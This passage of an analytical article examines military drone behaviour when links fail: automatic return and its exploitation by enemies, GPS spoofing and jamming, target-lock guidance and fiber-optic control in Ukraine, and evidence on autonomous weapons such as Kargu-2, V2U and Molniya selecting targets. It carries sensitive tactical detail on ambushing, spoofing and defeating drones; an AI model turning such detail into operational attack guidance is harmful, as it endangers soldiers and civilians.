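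Returning can still be worthwhile for the drone's owner. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that the maker of the MiS-35, a Russian six-rotor bomber drone, advertises a function that guides it back toward its launch point under jamming. If the function works, the Russian crew keeps its drone, even though Ukrainian jamming has stopped the attack.

False navigation signals can also disrupt a mission while the command link works, as they have with long-range attack drones in Ukraine. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) mentions spoofing that interfered with US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border.

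An enemy who knows the default may also be able to predict where to wait. If a drone climbs to a preset height and flies straight home, an observer can work out its route from its position and launch site. A fixed waiting point like the Shadow's would be an even better place for an ambush. No confirmed case of such an ambush appears to be public, but cases may be hard to recognize because an ambush on a return route looks like any other shootdown to outside observers.

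For a small drone, the bigger danger is that the enemy follows it to its crew. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper AiF reported that an interceptor drone had latched onto a heavy Ukrainian multicopter and tracked it to its landing site (*Российский FPV-дрон необычным способом выследил позиции ВСУ*, 2026). This is the only account of the incident, and it comes from one side in the war. An enemy could follow a drone on an ordinary flight home in the same way, but a lost-link return is more dangerous because the enemy can choose when it happens and the crew cannot divert the drone if they notice something following it.

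CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports that the small DJI Mavic quadcopters used in Ukraine are modified on an industrial scale to stop their built-in broadcasts, which can reveal where a drone and its pilot are. A default that sends the drone back to its takeoff point partly undoes that precaution.

### Hiding the route from the enemy

Friendly air defenses need drones to behave predictably for much the same reason as air traffic controllers do. A drone approaching from the enemy's side with nobody in control looks like an attack. The simplest way to avoid shooting it down is to agree beforehand on a corridor and height for returning drones. An enemy who learns of the corridor can ambush drones in it, or send attack drones through it, hoping the defenders will hold their fire.

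One answer is to share the lost-link profile only with friendly forces. Crews of large military drones already load a profile for each mission, so this needs no new technology. But everyone who has to recognize the aircraft needs a current copy, and any copy can leak. Someone with an outdated copy may shoot down a friendly drone or fail to clear its path. An enemy can also learn the routine by jamming a drone and watching what it does. The Iranian engineer said Iran had been observing American drones since 2007 and had learned from ones it had brought down.

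Changing the profile makes such observations less useful. If a drone returns by one of five corridors picked at random and the enemy can cover only one, the chance of meeting the ambush is one in five. But all five corridors have to be clear of obstacles and other traffic, and the air defenders have to recognize friendly drones in each. Frequent changes also create more chances for mistakes like the one that caused the Air Force to lose a Reaper in September 2023.

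The crew of a small drone can set the home point some distance from their own position. This takes little effort, but someone has to walk there to collect the drone, perhaps under observation, and the ground must be safe to land on.

### Making the return harder to mislead

Inertial navigation uses no outside signal that an attacker could fake, but its errors grow with time, and correcting them with GPS makes the aircraft vulnerable to false positions again. Humphreys told Congress that a spoofer might induce a false acceleration of 0.5 meters per second squared in a small drone without detection by its inertial sensors, compared with 0.1 in a larger aircraft with better sensors. After one minute, those false accelerations would shift the estimated position by 900 and 180 meters, respectively.

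Ignoring GPS altogether avoids this but leaves the drone to drift. A drone well off its route may hit high ground, stray into other traffic or miss the runway. The drone therefore needs another way to find its position near the end of its flight, such as cameras or a local crew with a direct radio link.

Encrypted military signals are the most direct protection against counterfeit GPS signals, but an enemy can still jam them. Designers have to decide whether the drone may switch to civilian GPS when that happens. Allowing the switch lets an attacker try the method that experts suggested was used on the RQ-170, but without it the drone could lose its position entirely and have to come down wherever it is. In 2013, Wesson and Humphreys wrote that a drone could respond to a jammed control link by returning home, but that there was no satisfactory solution if GPS was blocked too. Camera navigation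 like that of the Skydio X10 now offers a partial solution when visibility is good.

Digital signatures could let civilian receivers recognize genuine GPS signals. Under proposals that Shepard and colleagues discussed in 2012, a receiver could have authenticated each signal only once every five minutes. A drone flying at 30 meters per second covers 9 km in that time.

Software can also look for signs of spoofing and stop using GPS when it finds them, but the 2026 survey describes stealthy spoofing as difficult to detect. Machine-learning detectors show promise, but they lack representative training data and are hard to validate in real flight. False alarms are also a problem, because a drone that rejects genuine signals loses its best means of getting home.

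The drone then needs a rule for when to resume using GPS. One model that Noh and colleagues examined did not leave its fail-safe mode automatically after repeated GPS errors. This makes it harder to hijack, but if the command link is also down, a brief, harmless GPS fault could leave it hovering until its battery runs low.

### Switching the return off

A crew can also disable the automatic return so that an enemy can't use it to find them or set an ambush. A drone that loses its link then has to hover, perhaps within range of the jammer, or land where it is, where the enemy might capture it. It also loses its protection against ordinary failures, such as a dead satellite antenna. Disabling the return makes more sense for a cheap quadcopter near the front line than for a Reaper, which can do much more damage if it comes down in the wrong place.

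On an aircraft like the RQ-170, the secrets on board may matter more than the airframe. According to Government Executive, officials had hoped the drone would destroy itself, but it did not. Destroying a drone in flight endangers anyone underneath, but its data can be erased without that risk as long as the flight software is left intact.

The RQ-170 also had a default of this kind. Government Executive reported that several of the drone's software packages would corrupt themselves if its communications system did not receive the right queries at certain points. Such a safeguard can destroy useful intelligence after a harmless outage, and it can also fail. Fox News reported that the faulty data stream might have prevented the drone from dumping the intelligence it had collected. With the link gone, US officials could not tell which software packages were still intact.

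## Strike drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after jamming

A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Both armies in Ukraine use these drones mostly as one-way weapons. Flying home after a lost link makes little sense because the drone may cost only a few hundred dollars and would return to its crew with a live warhead. Most uncrewed vehicles in the war have no useful default behavior. When jamming or terrain cuts the link, they usually fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to CSIS in 2026. A failed strike also wastes the work of three to six crew members.

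Engineers have tried to counter jamming in two main ways. Some drones carry software that completes the attack without the pilot, while others trail a fiber-optic cable that keeps the pilot connected until impact.

### Why the link fails near the target

Radio needs a nearly clear path, and a diving drone often loses it. If the pilot's antenna stands 5 meters high and the target is 10 km away, 1 km behind a line of 20-meter trees, the pilot loses contact once the drone is below about 22 meters. In a 30-degree dive, the drone flies the last 44 meters without contact, which takes about two seconds. A drone that comes in low along a road is out of contact for much longer. A second drone can relay the signal from above, but crews don't always have one.

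Jammers usually cut the link earlier. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. An assessment by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, lists short-range jammers, nets and bar armor as common protection for Russian vehicles and fighting positions, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace.

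A jammer beside the target mainly blocks the pilot's commands, because the drone's receiver is so close to the jammer. The video signal travels to a receiver far from the jammer and tends to fail only when the drone drops behind an obstacle. A pilot may therefore see the target clearly but be unable to steer toward it.

Satellite links can also fail at the same moment because of the drone's own movement. The Hornet, a winged attack drone, communicates with its operator through Starlink but can lose the signal in sharp maneuvers or steep dives. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, described the problem in an interview relayed by 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged that Ukrainian crews also lose drones to their own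 side's jammers.

### One attack in seconds and meters

For example, a drone might fly at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a parked truck with a jammer that has a range of 300 meters. The pilot marks the truck when the drone is 500 meters away.

| Time | Distance to the truck | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 500 m | The pilot marks the truck and the software takes over the steering |
| 0–10 s | 500–300 m | The link still works, so the pilot can watch, correct or cancel |
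| 10 s | 300 m | The jammer cuts the link |
| 10–25 s | 300–0 m | The drone flies alone |
| 25 s | 0 m | The drone hits the truck |

The drone has to fly without a link to its operator for 15 seconds. If the truck drives away with its jammer at 10 meters per second, the drone closes the distance half as fast and flies alone for 30 seconds. If the truck drives toward the drone at the same speed, the time falls to 10 seconds.

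Without guidance software, a drone that holds its last course from 300 meters away will miss by about 10 meters if it is two degrees off. A truck crossing its path at 10 meters per second will have moved 150 meters in the 15 seconds the drone takes to arrive. Waiting for the link to return doesn't help much, because a ten-second link timeout, the factory setting on the Skydio X10, would use up two-thirds of the remaining flight.

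Some drones use a simpler default to cross a jammed area before the attack begins. CSIS describes a cruise mode on the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the area. At 20 meters per second, crossing a 2 km belt of jamming takes 100 seconds. The pilot then needs a working link to find a target.

### How target lock works

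To set a target lock, the pilot places a frame around an object in the camera image, and the software records how that part of the image looks. In the next image, it searches nearby for the best match, moves the frame there and steers the drone toward the object. At 30 images per second, it does this 450 times in 15 seconds of flight without the link. The object changes little from one image to the next, so a small, cheap computer can keep up. All the processing happens on board, so the link is no longer necessary once the pilot has marked the object.

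CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such modules. When the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck and the software took control. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. After the VGI-9 locks on, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, for example to aim at thinner armor.

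The lock also helps when nobody is jamming. Operators told CSIS that their signals could lag by two to three seconds, enough time for a drone at this speed to travel 40 to 60 meters. Terminal guidance (steering in the last part of an attack) removes that delay. It also takes over the hardest part of the flying, and crews can learn to use it in less than a day.

### How it goes wrong

The software tracks a target by its appearance, so anything that changes or hides that appearance can break the lock. Smoke or dust can hide the truck for a second or two. A truck that drives from sunlight into shade may no longer resemble the stored picture. Small errors can add up until the frame slides from the truck to its shadow or the road behind it. When two similar trucks pass each other, the software may start tracking the wrong one. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness, decoys and camouflage among the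 conditions that cause problems for these systems.

If the pilot marks the wrong object, the mistake is harder to notice because the lock still works normally. At 500 meters, a camera with a 90-degree view takes in a strip 1,000 meters wide. If the picture is 700 pixels across, a 7-meter truck spans only five of them. Systems of this kind therefore enlarge part of the picture for the pilot, but many drones still use cheap analog video with poor resolution, and enlarging it adds no detail. At such distances, the crew may have to rely on a reconnaissance drone to determine whether the truck is military.

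A pilot who marks the target from farther away has more time to cancel the attack but sees it less clearly. In the example above, marking the truck from 1,000 meters would give him 35 seconds to cancel before the jamming starts instead of 10, but the truck would look half as large on his screen.

If the software loses the object while the link works, the pilot can mark it again or fly manually. After jamming, the software needs a default. Holding the last course is reasonable when smoke hides a parked vehicle 50 meters ahead, but from 300 meters the drone will probably miss. Searching for the object again may save the attack, but the drone might choose a similar object instead. The drone could also climb or turn back until the pilot regains control, though this uses battery power and exposes it to fire. Another option is to crash deliberately. Manufacturers advertise how their drones perform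 when tracking succeeds but publish much less about what they do when it fails.

Even a good lock has limited precision. CSIS reports that operators expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", which means the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss the places where its armor is weak. ZIR System, another Ukrainian developer, claims a precision of about 90 centimeters.

### What the two sides use

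*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* describes an early stage, when Ukraine had dozens of such systems and had installed some in thousands of drones, and Russia was also using the technology. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year.

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module has since become one of the best-documented products. It consists of a camera and a small computer board, and CSIS put its price at $50 to $100. In September 2025, The Fourth Law and the drone manufacturer Vyriy announced mass production of a drone with the module built in, according to Hubina (2025), *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*. The drone cost 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. A night version with a thermal camera, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, costs 48,000 hryvnias and reaches up to 30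 km, according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

In July 2026 The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest drone producers, had a third model certified, the Kolibri 10 Advance. Its operator can mark a target from up to 1,000 meters, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. DroneXL (2026) found one account putting its range at more than 40 km and another putting it at 15 to 30 km, depending on the warhead. The lower figure is the safer guide to its range with a useful load. The same article cites a report that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month.

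That is a large number, but Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Around the time of the Vyriy announcement, The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said he expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. His company's modules still seem to reach only a minority of drones, though other suppliers add to the total.

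The largest known foreign delivery uses the Skynode S, a computer and software package from the Swiss-American company Auterion. Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with it in July 2026, and the German government is paying for them, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*. The operator marks a target through the camera, and the drone then flies into it on its own, even if both the radio link and satellite navigation have failed.

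The Hornet is larger and operates much farther behind the front. Euromaidan Press estimates its price at $5,000 to $12,000 and reports that a Ukrainian corps uses it, among other drones, over roads up to 160 km behind the front line. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a Ukrainian unit said it had fitted Starlink to its winged attack drones and could now strike deep targets with basically the same aircraft it used at 50 km. On these drones, the software is mostly needed during short interruptions in an otherwise good link.

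Russia's best-known weapon of this type is the Lancet, a loitering munition that can circle over an area until its operator picks a target. Its manufacturer, ZALA, says the Lancet-3 weighs 12 kg, carries a 3 kg warhead, and has a flight time of 40 minutes and a range of 40 km. Press reports put its price at around $35,000, enough to buy almost 80 of the Vyriy drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, discussed machine vision on the Lancet-3 in June 2025 and reported that Russia was also mass-producing a homing drone called the Tyuvik. Independent figures on the Lancet's current output and hit rate are scarce.

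In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, the drones continued along programmed routes after losing their signal and struck their assigned targets automatically, according to 24 Канал. Conditions were favorable because trucks had carried the drones close to the bases and the targets were parked aircraft, which are large, distinctive and easy to study beforehand. Attacks near the front are harder when the target is, for example, a truck on a smoky road.

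### Where the hit rates come from

Supporters of terminal guidance often quote a rise in success rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but the public figures come from different people who counted different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 60–80% fail | Ukrainian first-person-view drones that do not reach their target | Users: field visits by Watling and Reynolds |
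| 10–15% succeed; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Missions of small, cheap first-person-view drones | Users: front-line operators who spoke to CSIS |
| 10–20% rises to 70–80% | Successful attacks without and with autonomous navigation | Users and makers: people interviewed by CSIS |
| Two to four times better | "Effectiveness" of strikes with the TFL-1 | Maker: The Fourth Law's chief executive |
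| 10 hits in 10 launches | The first launches in a trial of the TFL-1 | User: a front-line unit, through Le Monde and RBC-Ukraine |

Watling and Reynolds report the failure rate in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which RUSI published in early 2025. They visited five Ukrainian brigades and several assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and found that the rate varied with pilot skill and the part of the front. They describe their work as field notes, not an academic study. The rate includes failures from every cause, including pilot error and broken parts, so it doesn't show how many failures jamming alone caused.

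The well-known 70 to 80 percent figure rests on the agreement of several people from Ukrainian military organizations and companies, and some of those companies sell the software. CSIS did not run a trial or count launches. It puts the gain at three to four times, but its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. For highly skilled pilots, who already succeed in 30 to 50 percent of missions, the gain would be less than threefold.

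The Fourth Law's claim is lower than the CSIS figure. If a drone without the module succeeds 10 to 20 percent of the time, a two- to fourfold improvement would raise that to between 20 and 80 percent. The company says the module adds about 10 percent to the drone's price, so even doubling the success rate would cut the cost per hit by almost half.

The success rate depends on whether it counts every drone launched or only those that locked onto a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before the pilot can mark a target, and hits with 48 of the remaining 60, the success rate is 80 percent after lock but 48 percent of all launches. None of the published figures clearly distinguishes between the two. Jamming also makes hits harder to confirm because the pilot's screen may have gone blank, so the unit needs a second drone to watch the impact.

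In the trial reported by RBC-Ukraine, the software flew the last 400 to 500 meters, and the first ten launches all hit. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A drone that hits three times out of four would hit ten times in a row in about one of every 18 such trials. Trials are also usually easier than combat.

Units may also save guided drones for difficult targets, which would make the software look worse than it is. In an account excerpted by the AI Incident Database, C. J. Chivers of The New York Times describes Ukrainian attempts to strike a building in Borysivka. After Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones, the crew making the third attempt received a Bumblebee, a target-locking drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. But crews may instead send guided drones mainly when the weather is clear and the target is easy to see, which would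 inflate the results.

There is better evidence that the method works at all. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russians, in which a Ukrainian drone locks on and keeps going after losing its signal. In Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of Ukraine's 58th brigade, said his pilots had used the TFL-1 since March 2025 and called it "a truly effective system". An article about the company's funding is a friendly setting, but his brigade was using the product in combat. Terminal guidance probably raises the hit rate considerably under jamming, but nobody has publicly shown by how much.

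### The cable as a rival

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fiber behind it as it flies. The fiber carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, so there is no radio signal to jam or to lose when the drone drops below the radio horizon. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away in the last second.

Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that drones controlled by cable made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but the shift is hard to reconcile with the view of Trench Art, a military affairs newsletter, that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. A unit that trusted software to finish the attack would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a cable.

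The main drawback of fiber-optic control is the weight of the cable. Ordinary communications fiber, a quarter of a millimeter thick with its coating, weighs about 70 grams per kilometer, so 10 km weighs 0.7 kg and 20 km weighs 1.4 kg, without the spool. The Kolibri 10 Advance carries a warhead of 1 to 4 kg, so on a drone of that size a long cable takes up a large share of the payload. Spools of 10 to 20 km have been common, and longer ones exist. The fiber must cover the whole flight path, so a drone that flies 15 km around a wood to reach a target 10 km away needs 15 km of fiber.

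Cables can also break if they snag on trees, fences or power lines or get caught in the drone's own propellers, and the pilot has to avoid tight turns. Reliable figures on how often cables break are hard to find, but the risk grows with distance. If each kilometer carried a 2 percent chance of a break, about 18 percent of cables would break within 10 km and 33 percent within 20 km. A drone whose cable breaks loses its link and, without a backup, crashes. The fiber left on the ground may also lead an enemy back toward the crew, as a drone's automatic return can.

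Software is lighter and cheaper than a cable and doesn't restrict the route, but the pilot must be able to see and mark the target before the link fails. With a cable, the pilot can fly behind a building or into a shed and look around before deciding. The pilot can also tell a decoy from a real gun at 20 meters, whereas a drone locked on from 500 meters would already be committed to the attack. Neither method helps much against nets over roads.

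The choice therefore depends on the target. A cable suits positions within its length that need a close look, while a lock suits vehicles in the open, moving targets and targets beyond the cable's reach. A drone could also carry both and use the lock if the cable breaks. Operators still use radio as well. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported that operators compete over frequencies and exploit momentary weaknesses, and that they increasingly use "motherships", larger drones that carry first-person-view drones.

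### Who decides in the final seconds

Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make every decision to strike. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that this is also the practice. The operator chooses the target, and the software recognizes it, follows it, corrects the course and guides the final approach. The operator's choice of target would make the drone semi-autonomous under US policy.

The operator's role can be quite small. According to UNITED24 Media, the Hornet's software highlights objects in the picture and the operator approves some of them. Approving a highlighted truck is still a decision, but it differs from searching a road oneself, and a hurried operator may trust the highlighting too much.

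Ukrainian companies and officials value autonomy for reasons besides jamming. Mykyta Rozhkov of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics said it lets one operator control more systems at once, which matters to an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Part of that gain comes from supervising each system less. In the example above, the pilot had ten seconds to cancel the attack before the jamming began. A pilot watching five such attacks at once would have an average of two seconds for each.

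The army rewards units for using the software. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment. A hit with a homing drone earns one extra point. According to dev.ua, a point buys about 10,000 hryvnias' worth of equipment, more than half the price of a Vyriy drone with the TFL-1. This encourages crews to use the lock even where flying by hand would work.

Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports this in the introduction to an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law. The headline is his view that development can no longer be stopped. His company has an obvious interest in that view, and its published plans move from terminal guidance toward drones that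 find their own targets.

Even if the pilot marked the right target and the software stays locked on it, the decision to strike can be out of date when the drone arrives. In 15 seconds a person can walk about 20 meters, enough to come out of a house and reach the truck. A pilot controlling the drone through a cable could see this and steer away. After jamming, the pilot cannot call off the attack, and software that only follows the truck will continue it.

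## Weapons that search for targets without a link

A target lock follows an object that a pilot has marked, but some weapons need no marked object. A person chooses an area and a kind of target before launch, and the software strikes something in that area that matches a stored description of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this description a "target profile" in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the laws of war. The user doesn't choose the specific object or the exact time and place of the strike.

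A weapon designed to search for targets without a link doesn't need a separate lost-link procedure, because its normal mission already runs without orders. If it does have a link and loses it, it keeps searching, but nobody can call it back. The danger depends largely on how well its target profile separates targets from everything else.

### Harpy and Harop

Since the 1990s, armed forces have used the Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries that hunts air defense radars. A crew fires it from the ground toward an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge in Rešlová's collection. When its seeker picks up a radar's signal, it dives onto the transmitter. The long wait matters because crews often switch off their radars to avoid such attacks. A radar that is off can't guide missiles, so the Harpy can help its owner even without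 hitting anything.

Users could accept a radar-hunting weapon with no link because radars are unusually easy for a machine to identify. They transmit powerful pulses in patterns that engineers can record beforehand, and people, cars and houses emit nothing similar. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. An air defense radar is also military equipment regardless of what its crew is doing, while a truck's status depends on its use. A radio link to an operator would have added little to the identification, and the enemy could have jammed it.

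The seeker cannot detect people standing next to the radar, and it may home on a decoy transmitter. If both sides own the same model of radar, the seeker cannot distinguish them by signal alone. Users therefore have to limit where and when the weapon searches. The ICRC observed in 2021 that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close human supervision. A Harpy over enemy air defenses can meet all of these conditions except close human supervision.

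The later Harop, from the same company, has a camera and a link to an operator, who can choose a target, approve the attack and break it off before impact, after which the weapon resumes circling. The camera lets it attack things that emit nothing, such as a radar that is switched off, but many harmless objects also look like targets on camera, so the operator's judgment matters more. The link also makes the weapon vulnerable to jamming. Some descriptions credit the Harop with a radar-homing mode as well, which would let it find targets without an operator.

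A weapon that relies on a camera and has no operator faces a harder problem than the Harpy. Suppose it flies past 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones, and its software correctly flags nine of the military vehicles but also flags only 1 percent of the civilian ones. That makes nine real targets and ten false ones, so if the weapon strikes the first vehicle it flags, it is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

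### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. It became widely known through one paragraph in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo. The paragraph describes an offensive that the UN-backed government in Tripoli began in March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. According to the Panel, uncrewed combat aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "fire, forget and find".

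The Panel's list of embargo violations includes the Kargu-2, with the date 27 May 2020, and names Turkey as responsible, which is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya. The paragraph also states plainly that such weapons had been set up to attack without a link. But it doesn't identify any attack, by date, place or victim, in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The "or" leaves open whether piloted drones hit the convoys instead. Even a weapon that doesn't require a link may have had one throughout. The word "find" is the only sign that the weapons searched for targets, because a drone with a target lock doesn't require a link either once an operator has marked a truck.

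News coverage made the evidence look stronger than it was. The Verge's otherwise careful article took a paragraph in the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's report to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons. In the report, the phrase directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defense systems and seems to refer to them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also pointed out that the report does not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone.

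Experts interpreted the paragraph differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He also noted that artillery and rockets were used in the same fighting. Even a witness might not have been able to tell, because Kallenborn said the drone looks exactly the same when an operator is flying it.

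The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an attack required "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, also rejected the claim, citing the Turkish armed forces' procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. That procedure covers how Turkish troops are supposed to use a weapon, but not what its software can do or how their Libyan allies used it. STM had advertised the drone's onboard machine learning as effective against stationary and moving targets, including people.

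The company also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In a 2025 press release, STM calls a new version that homes on radio signals "fully autonomous", but describes a test in which it located the pilot of a first-person-view drone and dived "under operator control". This version applies the Harpy's method to a much broader signature, since drone pilots' transmitters can resemble civilian radio equipment. The public evidence suggests that the weapon may have been able to attack autonomously in Libya, but does not prove that it did.

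### What wrecks of the V2U show

Evidence on Russia's V2U, a small winged attack drone, is better because Ukraine has recovered several. Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in northeastern Ukraine (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg over 40 to 60 km, and a gasoline version flies more than 100 km, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

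| Function | What investigators found | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module for AI, on a Chinese circuit board | The drone can run recognition software in flight |
| Navigation | A camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, a downward-facing laser sensor and a single GPS module | The drone compares the ground below with stored images |
| Communication | Modems in drones from June and July 2025, but none in drones from October and November | Later versions fly without an operator |
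| Target search | Reportedly, an image-recognition program called YOLOv5 | The drone finds and selects targets itself |
| Group flight | Distinctive markings painted on the wings | The drones recognize one another by camera |

Sources for the findings on navigation include Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It is plausible but less certain that the drone steers by camera, which Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* presents as a presumption. Whether the drone also picks its targets cannot be determined from its computer, because the same module can run camera navigation or a target lock. Calibre Defence noted that the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its makers had trained the software well, but that the assessment probably involved "a lot of nuance".

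Operators could also fly the early version by hand through a Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media. A person may therefore have chosen the targets of some early attacks.

The later V2U drones had no modem, so nobody could have chosen or canceled a target after launch. That doesn't prove the drones searched for targets, because a drone without a radio can also fly to a building whose coordinates someone has entered. Their use of YOLOv5 is better evidence of searching, because that program finds objects in an image and normally labels each with a type, such as "truck". However, CSIS describes the V2U's recognition as based on contrast, shape and motion rather than on what an object is, which is hard to reconcile with the use of YOLOv5.

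The claims about group flight are based mostly on observation from the ground. CSIS reports that six or seven V2Us fly together at staggered heights, and that if air defenses shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS suggests that the drones keep track of one another by their wing markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Drones flying the same stored route at intervals could look much the same, although that would not explain the regrouping.

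CSIS also cites an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled and then struck. This would be the clearest case of the V2U selecting its own targets, but the drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected at least one of the seven. Outside observers would also have had trouble knowing the original plan.

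### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS's July 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* gives two different answers on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems. In its discussion of drones, CSIS writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later, in urging the United States to experiment more, it writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". CSIS's separate study of Russian drones concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded one.

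The two statements are compatible if they refer to different things. For CSIS, genuine autonomy means that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. A V2U that follows a planned route and then picks a vehicle does not meet that definition, but it could still be an autonomous weapon under US policy because it chooses what to strike. CSIS blurs the distinction by calling the V2U "fully autonomous" in the sentence after its denial.

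On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, identifies the drone as a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced model. Ukrainian investigators believe that people programmed the approximate destination and that software then looked for objects to steer into, such as propane tanks, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the Times investigation.

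The drones' data was not encrypted, so investigators could read it. They found images and maps recorded in flight, and code that showed what kinds of objects the software was trained to attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports that the object-recognition code was readable. The data and code are stronger evidence of target selection than a computer module or a missing modem, but the evidence comes from one side in the war. Tu.no also reports that the data came from drones that had not exploded, so it is unclear how much came from the one that killed the three people.

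Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. However, people apparently chose the gas station, and the software chose what to hit there. A lawyer might argue that an operator had selected the gas station's tanks as a specific group, like the column of tanks in the US definition. The victims died because the drone hit a wall, not because the software had identified them as targets.

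The use of a Molniya may matter more than the single attack. The ordinary Molniya follows only an object that an operator has locked onto, CSIS reports, and early models cost about $300. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Nvidia's module costs a few thousand Norwegian kroner (several hundred dollars), so adding it could double the price of the cheapest version. Even so, Russia could add target search to far more Molniyas than Lancets for the same money.

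Ukraine may have tested such a weapon earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that ten drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched with onboard AI and struck without further human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, which would contradict its stated position. The account comes from one person in the drone industry, so it is weaker evidence than readable code recovered from a wreck.

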